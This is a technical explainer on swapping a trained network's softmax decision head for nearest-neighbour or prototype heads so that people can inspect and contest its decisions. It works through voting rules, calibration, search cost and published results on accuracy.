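# Replacing a model's decision head at deployment to make its decisions easier to oversee

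## What a decision head is and what replacing it involves

A neural network that classifies inputs works in two stages. Most of its layers turn the input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers, and a short last step, the decision head, turns that list into an answer. A head swap replaces the decision head after training and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The usual head is a formula with learned weights. The replacements that matter for oversight look up stored examples that resemble the input and use their labels to choose an answer. A person can look at such an example, dispute its label, or notice that it does not resemble the input. Experiments are needed to show whether people get these benefits in practice and how much the swap reduces accuracy.

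### The encoder and the head

The encoder is the part of the network that produces the list of numbers. It is a function f that maps an input x to a vector z = f(x), the input's representation (many papers say embedding). The decision head is the function g that turns z into a label, a score or a next word, so the whole network computes g(f(x)). *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses "classification head" in this sense, for the final layer that maps the representation to a class.

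Where to cut is partly a choice, since a network is a stack of layers and an engineer could divide it anywhere. Engineers usually cut just before the last layer, which leaves a very small head. For example, the head held 603 of the 131,843 parameters in the drone-navigation network that Lee, Clarke and colleagues divided in *Improving Trust in Deep Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*.

That last layer is nearly always linear, with a softmax after it; *Fix your classifier* (2018) sets out the standard form. For each class c the head stores a weight vector w_c, as long as z, and an offset b_c. It computes a score for every class and then converts the scores into probabilities:

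s_c = w_c · z + b_c

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The dot in the first line means that the head multiplies each entry of z by the matching weight and adds up the products. The softmax in the second line turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the encoder and head together so that the correct class gets a high probability. The encoder therefore learns to produce vectors that a linear rule can separate by class, but this objective does not require neighbouring vectors to come from inputs that a person would find alike.

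The weights are the same for every input, so on their own they describe a class in general. Someone checking a single decision needs the individual products of weight and entry. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 of these per class on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested whether people could make use of such a head. They showed annotators pictures of five features that the head used for an unnamed class, along with the weights, and asked which of three images fitted best. With the ordinary head, annotators picked the network's highest-scoring image 35.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With a head refitted to use only 20 to 30 features per class, they picked it 63.0% of the time.

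Reading only the largest weights does not solve this problem. When Wong and colleagues restricted the ordinary ImageNet head to its ten top-weighted features per class, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5%, and using only the remaining features still gave 55.2%. In a classifier of film-review sentiment, the top five features alone gave accuracy barely above chance, compared with 91.5% for the full head. A short list of "main reasons" drawn from heads like these would misdescribe how they decide.

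Some recent work suggests that the individual numbers may be easier to interpret. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) reports that ordinary improvements to the design of an older image network made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where earlier researchers had found almost none. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons in language models contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. If the entries of z have readable names, the annotators' task gets easier, but the sum is still long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons a language model needs for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many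 as the smallest. The comparison is loose because those neurons are inside the network rather than terms in the head, but an explanation can evidently be long even when its parts are readable.

One weakness of the probabilities is that they depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to each score in the example above still gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They also have to sum to one, even for an input that resembles nothing in the training data. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, observe that a network may give two labels equal probability either because the input is ambiguous or because the network was trained on nothing similar and is extrapolating, a difference that matters to an overseer deciding what to do next.

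### What counts as a head swap

A trained network can be written as g(f(x)), where f is the encoder and g is the decision head. A head swap freezes f, so that its weights no longer change, and replaces g with a new head h. The system's answer is then h(f(x)). The encoder must be fully trained before h is added, and h must produce the answer that people act on. An example-based h uses a case library, a set of stored labelled examples that is also called a datastore, memory or support set in papers.

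Deciding by stored example is much older than deep learning. The standard reference for the nearest-neighbour rule is a 1967 paper by Cover and Hart. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) recount in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* that the wider family, instance-based learning, was a popular alternative to fitting a model until deep networks took over. It did poorly on images because the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor measure of how similar their contents are. Distances between a network's internal vectors are a better measure. Papernot and McDaniel credit Caruana with the early suggestion that comparing these vectors could identify the training examples that best explain an output. In 2018 they built a classifier that searches for neighbours at every layer. Lee and colleagues simplified the scheme to one search, just before the head, followed by a vote.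 In 2020 Shekkizhar and Ortega's DeepNNK replaced the equal votes with weights calculated from the geometry of the neighbours.

The simplest replacement head needs no training. The procedure in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) runs the training set through a network up to a chosen layer and stores the resulting vectors with their labels. For a new input, it finds the k closest stored vectors and returns their most common label. *GraphNNK* (Bolević, Brajović and colleagues, 2026) replaces the softmax layer of a graph classifier with a slightly more elaborate method. It retrieves the 50 training graphs nearest to each input and solves for the non-negative weights that best reconstruct the input's vector from theirs. Most of the weights are zero, and the rest, scaled to sum to one, determine how much each neighbour's label counts in the decision.

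The result also shows how much a swap depends on the existing encoder. In one comparison, using the saved version of the network that did best in validation, the new head raised accuracy from 77.9% to 82.7%. On the version saved at the end of training, the new head generally did worse than the old one. This was a single dataset, but one would expect the dependence because the new head has no parameters that could compensate for the encoder.

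Other swaps involve some training. Khan and colleagues froze an image encoder and fitted two new heads to its vectors. One was a support vector machine, a linear rule chosen to leave a wide margin between classes. The other stored one vector, called a prototype, to represent each class, and assigned each image the class of the nearest prototype. Training this second head changed only the prototypes. The original linear head used the same frozen vectors, so any difference in behaviour among the three heads came from the decision rule. This is a large part of why swaps are useful to researchers. Both new heads are swaps, but the support vector machine only replaces one set of weights with another and gives an overseer no example to look at.

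A network trained from the start with an example-based head falls outside the definition, even if its head uses the same formula as a swapped-in one. Prototypical networks, for instance, assign an input to the class whose average vector is nearest, and their training shapes the encoder to suit that rule. The ProtoHead variant in *RepICL* (2026) is a swap because it applies this rule to an encoder that is already trained and frozen. In *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (2025), Ye, Leake and colleagues allow either a pretrained encoder or one that learns jointly with the neighbour-based head, and in their larger experiments the encoder kept learning. An organisation can apply a swap to a model it already runs and measure how much accuracy it loses relative to the old head on the same vectors. A jointly trained network has no old head to compare with, and its accuracy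 is poor evidence of how a swap would affect an existing model.

Some encoders never had a label head. Geirhos and colleagues used DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, and chose each image's category by a vote among stored images. This can reasonably count as a swap, since the encoder stays frozen and the vote replaces the linear head that engineers would otherwise fit.

Showing similar examples beside an unchanged softmax head explains the existing decision instead of changing how it is made. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call this a twin system, in which the network answers and a separate case-based system finds past cases to account for the answer. The method in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) weights each feature by its contribution to the predicted class, which tends to retrieve cases that the network puts in that same class.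 A viewer will then mostly see cases that agree with the network, whether or not it is right. Neighbours chosen by plain distance can disagree with the network, and *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) measures how often their labels match its prediction.

If the head computes the answer from the neighbours, removing a displayed example from the library and running the input again may change the answer. If a softmax head computes the answer and the neighbours are only shown alongside it, the answer cannot change until someone retrains the network.

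### Three properties an overseer might want

A decision is inspectable if an overseer can see what produced it and use that to judge whether it is right. It is contestable if someone can challenge an identifiable basis for it and a successful challenge changes the outcome. Abstention means declining to decide and passing the case to a person or another system.

A system's decisions can be inspectable or contestable, or the system can abstain, without the other two being true. Suppose a clinic uses software to label photographs of moles as harmless or suspicious. One version shows the doctor the three stored photographs that determined the label, but it always answers and the vendor has locked the library, so its decisions are only inspectable. Another version withholds the photographs for privacy and lists only the numbers of the records that voted. The doctor can't inspect the decision using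 record numbers alone, but a patient who proves that record 4,117 has the wrong diagnosis can have it corrected and the vote rerun, so the decision is contestable. A third version keeps its softmax head and abstains when its confidence is below 90%, referring those cases to a specialist, but it provides nothing that anyone can examine or dispute.

Installing an example-based head does not guarantee any of the three. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) cautions that with high-dimensional data, the neighbours may be too complex for a person to interpret directly. A plain vote also cannot decline to decide, because, as Ye and colleagues note, it retrieves the k nearest cases even when all of them are far from the input. Contestability has the strongest technical support, since operators can add or delete stored cases without retraining, but somebody still has to accept challenges and act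 on them.

### Terms for measuring a swap

The usual baseline is a linear probe, a linear head trained on frozen representations. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to run the labelled data through the encoder and train one linear classifier on the resulting vectors, without changing the encoder's weights. *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* (2026) explains that researchers rely on linear probes because the performance a newly trained head can reach indicates how much information about the task the vectors hold. Neighbour votes can serve the same purpose. In *iStructTab* (2026), a vote among 20 neighbours labelled 85.7% of skin-lesion cases correctly, compared with 85.2% for the model's softmax head. The vote was a check on the representation, and the softmax head still gave the answers, so the vote was a probe rather than a replacement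 head.

Coverage is the share of inputs that a system answers when it is allowed to abstain. It means little without the error rate on those answers. A system that answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 16 of them wrong has 80% coverage and a 2% error rate. A stricter confidence threshold would normally lower both. *iStructTab* reports both at a series of thresholds, but computes its confidence margin from the true label, which is not available at deployment. The resulting curve therefore describes the model, but a deployed system could not use the margin to decide when to abstain.

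AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a detector of wrong answers might give two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, three have the wrong answer scoring higher, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't account for how common positives are, so if errors are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

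An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data that engineers used to train or calibrate the model. After a head swap, an input can be unlike the encoder's training set, the case library, or both. Geirhos and colleagues took 64 categories of image from a collection built to have no overlap with ImageNet, and added labelled examples of them to a library of ImageNet images. The new images lay further from their nearest neighbours than ImageNet images did, which suggests they were unlike the encoder's training data. With examples in the library, the system still labelled about 87% of them correctly.

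## Nearest-neighbour heads

A nearest-neighbour head needs no training of its own, but an engineer still has to choose the number of neighbours, how to measure distance and how to weight each neighbour. Changing these settings can reverse individual decisions.

### From stored examples to a decision

The engineer builds the case library once by running the labelled examples through the frozen encoder and storing their vectors and labels. For each new input, the encoder produces a vector, called the query, and the head finds the k stored vectors closest to it. The head then adds up those neighbours' votes for each label and returns the label with the highest total.

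The vote uses only vectors and labels, so the system can run without the original images or texts. An overseer needs those originals to look at the neighbours.

One common measure is cosine distance, which Lee and colleagues use:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, and it ignores their lengths. The main alternative is Euclidean (straight-line) distance. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (Rajani, Krause and colleagues, 2020) uses Euclidean distance after rescaling every entry to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that entries with a wide range do not dominate.

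The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour head depends on the encoder. Ye and colleagues ran a neighbour vote on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and got 33.9% of the labels right. The same kind of vote on vectors from a frozen encoder got 64.7% right. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits, using the encoder raised accuracy from 46.9% to 86.9%.

### Weighting the votes

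Each label's score is the sum of the weights of the neighbours that carry it. If d_i is the distance to neighbour i and r_i is its rank, counting the nearest as 1, the usual weights are:

equal: w_i = 1

distance-weighted: w_i = exp(−d_i / T)

rank-weighted: w_i = 1 / (2 + r_i)

The temperature T sets how quickly a vote loses weight with distance. The nearest neighbour decides almost alone when T is very small, and the votes are nearly equal when T is very large. The rank rule comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who found that the other rules lost accuracy as k grew because they gave distant neighbours too much weight.

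Suppose a head sorts messages into harmful and allowed, and the five nearest stored messages lie at distances 0.10 (harmful), 0.12 (allowed), 0.15 (allowed), 0.30 (harmful) and 0.35 (harmful). The decision depends on the rule:

| Voting rule | Total for harmful | Total for allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, k = 5 | 3 | 2 | harmful |
| Equal, k = 3 | 1 | 2 | allowed |
| Rank-weighted, k = 5 | 0.643 | 0.450 | harmful |
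| Distance-weighted, k = 5, T = 0.05 | 0.1387 | 0.1405 | allowed |

The last result is very close, with 50.3% of the weight on allowed, and it depends on the temperature. Allowed wins when T is between about 0.05 and 0.21. Below that range, the nearest message, which is harmful, outweighs the next two. Above it, the two distant harmful messages get enough weight for harmful to win.

Published temperatures differ enough to change the decision in this example. *BarcodeMAE+* (2026), on a model that classifies organisms by their DNA, uses 0.02, and *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (2026) uses 0.07. Both papers weight neighbours by cosine similarity, which is 1 − d, so the weights have the same proportions as in the formula above. With the five messages here, 0.02 would give "harmful" and 0.07 would give "allowed". Neither value is wrong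 in general, because encoders differ in how widely they spread their vectors.

An overseer who sees only the five messages and their labels therefore can't work out the decision. A record of the decision also has to include k, the distance measure, the weighting rule and the temperature. It should also include the tie-breaking rule, which matters most when k is small. Lee and colleagues break a tie by choosing the tied label with the closest neighbour.

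### The forest-trail study

Lee and colleagues tested a head swap on a navigation task for drones. The network classifies images of a forest trail by whether the camera points left of the trail, along it or right of it. The images came from a hiker who wore three cameras, one facing forward and two angled to the sides, each recording ten frames a second. Each image was labelled according to which camera took it. After training an ordinary network on these images, the researchers replaced its last layer with an equal vote among the three nearest neighbours. They measured nearness by the cosine distance between the 200-number vectors produced by the second-to-last layer.

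The researchers first assigned frames to the training and test sets at random, and accuracy was nearly perfect. When they looked at the neighbours, they saw that each test image had an almost identical training image, taken a moment earlier or later, so the test was measuring how well the network recognised scenes it had already seen. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this. Finding the problem this way is the study's best evidence that the neighbours are useful to developers.

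They then split the data again, sorting the 25,868 images by time, cutting them into blocks of 64, and assigning about 60% of the blocks to training. They kept only the middle 32 images of each test block, which left at least 16 images between any test image and the training set. This produced 15,488 training images and 5,184 test images. At ten frames a second, 16 images cover at most 1.6 seconds of walking, so some test images may still have closely resembled images in the library. That would probably help a nearest-neighbour vote more than a linear head.

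The original head was right on 89.1% of the new test set and the neighbour vote on 89.8%. The difference is about 35 images, and Lee and colleagues report that the two heads were comparable, with small variations between training runs. The result supports the claim that the swap did not reduce accuracy on this task, but it doesn't show that the neighbour vote is better.

One might hope that a drone could act when all three neighbours agree and hand over to a person when they do not. The published vote counts make it possible to work out how well this would have gone:

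| Vote | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,287 | 261 | 94.3% |
| Not unanimous | 366 | 270 | 57.5% |
| All images | 4,653 | 531 | 89.8% |

Answering only when the vote is unanimous gives 87.7% coverage and lowers the error rate on answered images from 10.2% to 5.7%. Split votes are clearly riskier, so agreement is somewhat informative. But 261 of the 531 errors (49%) came from unanimous votes, and this rule would miss them all. Lee and colleagues concluded that agreement among neighbours is not a reliable sign of a correct answer. One likely reason is that the training frames also come from continuous video. The three nearest neighbours may be successive frames of the same scene, which would make their agreement hardly more informative than a single vote.

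Some neighbours also revealed mistakes in what the encoder treats as similar. In two cases, the network matched a path to rock walls of similar colour and texture, although a drone should fly towards a path and away from a wall. In another, it matched a tree's shadow on the ground to a tree's silhouette against the sky. A person could see from the images that these matches were poor. However, the researchers chose the examples themselves and did not test whether drone operators would notice such mistakes or make better decisions.

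### Heads trained together with the encoder

The encoder in the forest-trail study was trained with a linear head. Other researchers train the encoder and an example-based head together, so that training pulls examples of the same class closer together. These models show how much a frozen encoder might limit a nearest-neighbour head, although they don't involve swapping heads.

Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, let every training example vote. If h is the input's vector and h_i is the vector of training example i, the probability of class c is the share of the total weight that falls on examples labelled c:

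P(c) = Σ_{i: y_i = c} w_i / Σ_i w_i, where w_i = exp(−‖h − h_i‖²)

Comparing each example with the whole training set at every step would take too long, so during training the model predicts each example's label from the other examples in the same small batch. It uses the full training set only after training. Each pass through the data took about 50% longer than for a softmax network.

On eight of nine datasets of tables, images and text, the nearest-neighbour head's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of a softmax network of the same size. On the ninth, which concerns types of forest cover, it fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. These losses are small, but the complete explanation of a decision is a list of thousands of weighted examples. Card and colleagues measured how often a short list leads to the same label as the full vote. With five neighbours, the labels agreed for 98% of CIFAR-10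 images and film reviews. For forest cover they agreed only 77% of the time, rising to 83% with 100 neighbours. Whether five examples are a good summary or a misleading one therefore depends on the application, and a developer can check this before showing them to anyone.

The weights contain information that the probabilities leave out. In a test on clothing images, the four nearest neighbours of an ankle boot each had a weight of at least 0.96. For an unusual pair of wide-legged trousers, the highest weight was 0.27, although the label was correct. Card and colleagues turn these raw weights into a credibility score, which flags inputs with little support in the training data.

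Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, study a similar head, named after two statisticians who published the averaging rule in 1964. It uses distance instead of squared distance, and its training draws a new random set of stored examples for each batch. With ResNet-18, a small image network, the head had a higher error rate than a linear head on CIFAR-100 (27.6% against 26.9%) and dog breeds (38.1% against 37.4%), but a lower one on birds (47.0% against 49.8%), flowers (43.0% against 47.0%) and aircraft (39.9% against 49.4%). Wang and Sabuncu suggest that such a head suits tasks with little data and subtle differences between classes.

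They also report that the example-based head is better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence is closer to its actual accuracy. On the bird images its average gap was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 20.2 for the linear head. Adjusting the linear head's softmax temperature on held-out data removed most of this advantage, reducing its gap to 2.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the example-based head with the same adjustment. On the aircraft images the adjusted linear head was slightly better calibrated. Calibration alone is therefore a weak reason to replace a head.

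A more distinctive benefit is that anyone with the weights can calculate the effect of removing a particular example. If an example labelled c has a share w of the total weight, removing it changes the probability of c from p to (p − w) / (1 − w). Suppose the library held only the five messages from the earlier example, with T = 0.05. The nearest harmful message has 48.5% of the weight, and the probability of harmful is 49.7%. Removing that message would lower the probability to 2.4%. This calculation is exact and needs no retraining. With a fixed k and a larger library, the next nearest example would replace the removed one, so the system would have to repeat the vote.

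Wang and Sabuncu retrieved the ten training images closest to each test image, once with their own encoder and once with an encoder trained under a linear head. The neighbours from their own encoder shared the test image's label more often. If a nearest-neighbour head replaces a linear head at deployment, the neighbours it retrieves may therefore be less convincing to a person, even where the vote is accurate.

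Ye and colleagues give the head more learned parameters. Their model, NN-kNN, learns how much each entry of the vector matters, as well as a weight and a radius for each stored case. The radii replace the fixed k. A case has almost no influence on queries outside its radius, so a query far from every case activates very few of them. To limit computation, they compare each query with a sample of 500 or 2,000 cases, and the results below are for samples of 500. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews, with either five or two sentiment labels.

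| Head and encoder | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SST, 5 labels | SST, 2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 68.9% | 87.5% | 37.6% | 77.6% |
| Plain neighbour vote, frozen encoder | 64.7% | 86.9% | 35.2% | 78.2% |
| NN-kNN, frozen encoder | 58.5% | 75.0% | 36.3% | 78.5% |
| NN-kNN, trained with the encoder | 68.8% | 86.7% | 36.8% | 76.3% |

On images, NN-kNN nearly matched the original network when the encoder could adapt to it, but did much worse than a plain vote when the encoder was frozen. Ye and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to sampling, since the plain vote could use the whole library. On text, the differences were small and went in both directions. The researchers stopped training when test accuracy stopped improving, so the figures for all the trained models are probably somewhat too high. For someone replacing the head of an existing image model, it makes sense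 to try the plain vote before a head with more parameters.

Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, go further and use retrieval in every layer. They start from a known identity. If gradient descent trains a linear layer on inputs x_1 to x_T, its output for a new input q is exactly

W_0 q + Σ_t v_t (x_t · q)

where W_0 holds the starting weights and v_t is the correction that training made at step t. An ordinary linear head is therefore also a weighted sum over its training examples. This doesn't make it any easier to inspect, because the sum includes every training step and its terms are corrections instead of labels. A neighbour vote is readable because it involves few examples and each has a label that a person can check.

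Schlegel and colleagues replace the dot product with a similarity that favours close matches. The network must then store a new entry at every training step, so it keeps growing. They also tried a hybrid that adds an entry only when an input differs enough from earlier ones, and it matched the growing network at a small fraction of the size. They tested the approach on standard image datasets and synthetic tasks, so it is too early to say whether it would work for large models.

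### Using neighbours only when the original head is unsure

An organisation may not want to give up a head that works well. Rajani and colleagues keep the original head and let the neighbours decide only when its highest probability is at or below a threshold τ:

if max p_original > τ, use the original head's label; otherwise, use the neighbours' label

The neighbours' votes are weighted by squared Euclidean distance. The researchers chose τ, k and the temperature on held-out data. They tested the rule with two language encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

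The gains were largest on a dataset that people had written to fool such models. Accuracy there rose from 44.4% to 47.9% for RoBERTa and from 47.2% to 48.5% for BERT. On a standard dataset, it changed by 0.1 points or less. The thresholds ranged from 0.40 to 0.96, so the neighbours could be used for anything from rare exceptions to most of the uncertain cases.

This rule only partly replaces the original head, so it only partly improves oversight. Correcting a stored label can change only the decisions that are passed to the neighbours. It cannot fix the original head's confident mistakes, which are often the ones an overseer most wants to catch. The system should also record which head decided each case, since otherwise someone might assume that a decision was based on the neighbours when the original head made it.

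Rajani and colleagues also used the neighbours to study the model and its data. They took a training set of 1,666 sentence pairs, removed the 10% that the search retrieved most often, and retrained BERT. Its performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing a random 10%. The model evidently learned more from the frequently retrieved examples than from the average example, though this doesn't establish that particular neighbours caused a particular answer. In another test, they gave 10% of the pairs wrong labels and used disagreements between BERT's prediction and the nearest neighbour's label to flag suspect pairs. Of the flagged pairs, 84% were mislabelled, and they included 73% of all the mislabelled pairs, so this method could greatly reduce how much a reviewer has to read to find labelling errors.

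The neighbours of BERT's errors also exposed its reliance on colour words as a sign of contradiction. In one case, BERT wrongly answered "contradiction" for a pair that mentioned coloured shirts, and the nearest training examples were contradictions that also mentioned colours. A separate method for finding influential words confirmed this reliance.

### Search cost and smaller libraries

An exact neighbour search compares the query with every stored vector, so its time and memory grow in proportion to the library's size, while a linear head does the same amount of work however many examples it learned from. A million vectors of 1,000 numbers each take up about 4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and one query requires about a billion multiplications. Graphics processors do this quickly, and for small libraries the extra time and memory hardly matter. Wang and Sabuncu measured 4.00 milliseconds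 per prediction for a linear head on their bird images and 7.76 milliseconds for a neighbour search with the full training set as the library.

Larger libraries usually need approximate search. *Fast-MWEM* (2026), a paper on releasing private data, describes two standard methods. One groups the vectors into clusters and searches only those nearest to the query. The other links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query, so search time grows roughly with the logarithm of the library's size. Both can miss a true neighbour. *The Faiss library* (2024), which documents a widely used search package, bases the choice of method first on the size of the vector library and the available memory, then on the balance between accuracy and the time needed to build the index.

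*Towards In-context Scene Understanding* (2023) reports that, with libraries of 10 to 20 million entries, approximate search was several orders of magnitude faster than exact search and did little or no harm to results. Approximate search can still change individual decisions even when the average loss is very small. In the example of the five messages with T = 0.05, a search that missed the message at distance 0.12 would change the decision from allowed to harmful. For disputed cases, an operator could rerun the decision with exact search and see whether it stays the same.

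The alternative is to store fewer vectors. *DETree* (2025), on detecting text that people and AI wrote together, applies k-means clustering to each class separately and keeps one representative vector per cluster. This reduced the resources needed and improved performance, particularly where some classes had far more examples than others. Without compression, near-duplicates in a large class can skew the vote because there are so many of them. Compression can be slow, but *Randomized Weighted Distance Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Shafaei, Shahabi Sani and Lan, 2026) speeds up one method by replacing its exhaustive search for dense single-class regions with a random one. The faster version often takes only 0.1% to 1% of the original compression time and has similar accuracy.

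Clustering makes oversight harder because the centre of a cluster is an average, not a real example. An overseer can't look at it, and it has no original label to check. Wang and Sabuncu avoid this by keeping the real training example closest to each centre. With one example per class, their ResNet-18 error rates rose by less than one percentage point compared with the full library on all five datasets. Their encoder had learned to place examples of the same class close together, so a frozen encoder might need more examples per class to do as well.

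They also suggest using cluster centres for routine predictions and the full library to understand difficult cases. But the two libraries can produce different answers, and even when the answers match, the examples from the full library did not produce the original decision. If people need to contest decisions, it is safer to use real examples for the vote itself.

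## Prototype heads

A prototype head compares each input with a few vectors per class, called prototypes, instead of with every labelled example in the case library. A prototype may be the average of a class, the centre of a cluster within it, a selected real example, or a learned vector that stands for part of an image, such as a bird's wing. An overseer has far fewer items to check, but each prototype affects many more decisions, and some prototypes match no real example. Researchers built the heads described here for images, but others use prototypes to screen prompts sent to language models.

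### Classifying by the nearest average

The simplest prototype head stores one vector per class. It averages the representations of the n_c examples of class c, then gives a new input z the label of the nearest average:

μ_c = (1 / n_c) Σ_{i: y_i = c} z_i

label = the class c with the smallest ‖z − μ_c‖

*IDEAL* (Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, 2025) credits Snell and colleagues with proposing, in 2017, using a single prototype per class for tasks with few labelled examples.

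With Euclidean distance, this rule is a special case of a linear head. The squared distance expands to ‖z‖² − 2 μ_c · z + ‖μ_c‖², and the first term is the same for every class. The nearest average is therefore the one with the highest value of

μ_c · z − ‖μ_c‖² / 2

A class-mean head computes the usual linear score, with the class average as the weight vector. It can separate only classes that a linear probe could separate, but its weights come directly from known examples and need no training.

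An average summarises a class poorly when the class contains several distinct kinds of example. Suppose an encoder turns photographs of moles into two numbers. The library has two flat harmless moles at (0, 0) and (0, 2), two raised harmless moles at (8, 0) and (8, 2), and two suspicious moles at (2, 4) and (4, 4). The harmless average is (4, 1), which is far from every harmless mole, and the suspicious average is (3, 4). A new photograph at (0, 3) is 4.5 from the harmless average and 3.2 from the suspicious one, so the head labels it suspicious, even though its nearest neighbour is a harmless mole at distance 1. Giving the harmless class two prototypes, (0, 1) for flat moles and (8, 1) for raised ones, corrects the decision, because the photograph is only 2 from the flat prototype.

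### Scoring parts of an image

Many image encoders also produce a grid of vectors, one for each small region, or patch. A part-based head compares its prototypes with these patches, so it can show where in the image it found a match. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) sets out the standard form. For each prototype p_j, the head finds the most similar patch. It then adds up these similarities, using a separate set of weights for each class:

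g_j = max over patches z of sim(z, p_j)

s_c = Σ_j w_cj g_j

A softmax turns the class scores into probabilities.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced this design in a network called ProtoPNet. They measured similarity as

sim(z, p) = log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

where ε is a very small number. The result is large when the patch nearly matches the prototype and close to zero when it is far away. In one of their examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If these were the only two prototypes, and each had a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the other, the scores would be:

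clay-coloured: 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23

Brewer's: 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53

The softmax would give the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of about 98%, or 92% with the negative weights set to zero. Part of the confidence in the first case comes from the bird's poor match to another species, which is harder to show a person than a good match. ProtoPNet starts with weights of 1 and −0.5, and the last stage of its training pushes the negative weights towards zero.

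ProtoPNet changes the encoder during training, so it is not a head swap. The first of its three training stages adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together, so that patches move towards prototypes of their own class and away from those of other classes. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest training patch from its class, so an overseer can look at a real piece of a photograph. The third stage refits the final layer's weights.

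Moving a prototype to a real patch could change the model's decisions. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the gap between the two highest class scores is large enough. With ten prototypes per class, as in their experiments, the gap must be more than 13.8. In one of their examples, a strong match to a single prototype scores about 6.5, so the guarantee covers only very confident predictions.

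Across six encoder designs, ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped photographs of 200 bird species ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of an ordinary network with the same encoder design. Because ProtoPNet's encoder and head are trained together, these results are weak evidence about replacing only the head at deployment.

### Clustering the examples of each class

*IDEAL* uses the encoder as it is, with no further training. It runs the labelled images through the encoder, clusters each class's vectors with k-means, and keeps the cluster centres as prototypes. A new image gets the label of the nearest prototype. The user sees the closest prototypes with their labels and distances, and can also see the least similar ones. Since a cluster centre is not a real image, Angelov and colleagues suggest either showing the images in the cluster or using the real image nearest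 the centre as the prototype.

They compared these options on two sizes of vision transformer, a common type of image encoder. In the first two columns of results, the linear head and the prototypes use the same frozen encoder. EuroSAT contains satellite images, and the other datasets contain photographs of objects and animals.

| Dataset | Linear head, smaller encoder | Averages, smaller encoder | Averages, larger encoder | Real images, larger encoder |
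|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 95.6% | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.8% | 79.1% | 82.2% | 78.8% |
| STL-10 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Oxford Pets | 94.4% | 94.1% | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| EuroSAT | 95.2% | 91.3% | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.3% | 94.5% | 96.1% | 93.7% |

The averages scored within two points of the linear head on four datasets and almost four points lower on CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT. Older encoders gave less consistent results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The prototypes scored 6 to 8 points higher than the linear head on two ResNet encoders and 8 to 10 points lower on VGG-16. The researchers trained all the linear heads with the same learning rate, which may have suited some encoders better than others.

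Using real images instead of averages lowered accuracy on every dataset, by as much as five points on EuroSAT. A vote among several of the nearest real images can recover some of this loss, but the user then has more images to look at for each decision. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller encoder, accuracy was 95.6% with averages, 94.0% with the single nearest real image, and 95.3% with a vote among the nearest nine.

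These libraries were still large, with 5,000 prototypes for CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-101 encoder, a much smaller library of 12 averages per class did nearly as well, reaching 90.2% accuracy compared with 91.5% for 500 per class. Twelve randomly chosen images per class gave only 78.1%, so the choice of prototypes matters a lot when there are few of them.

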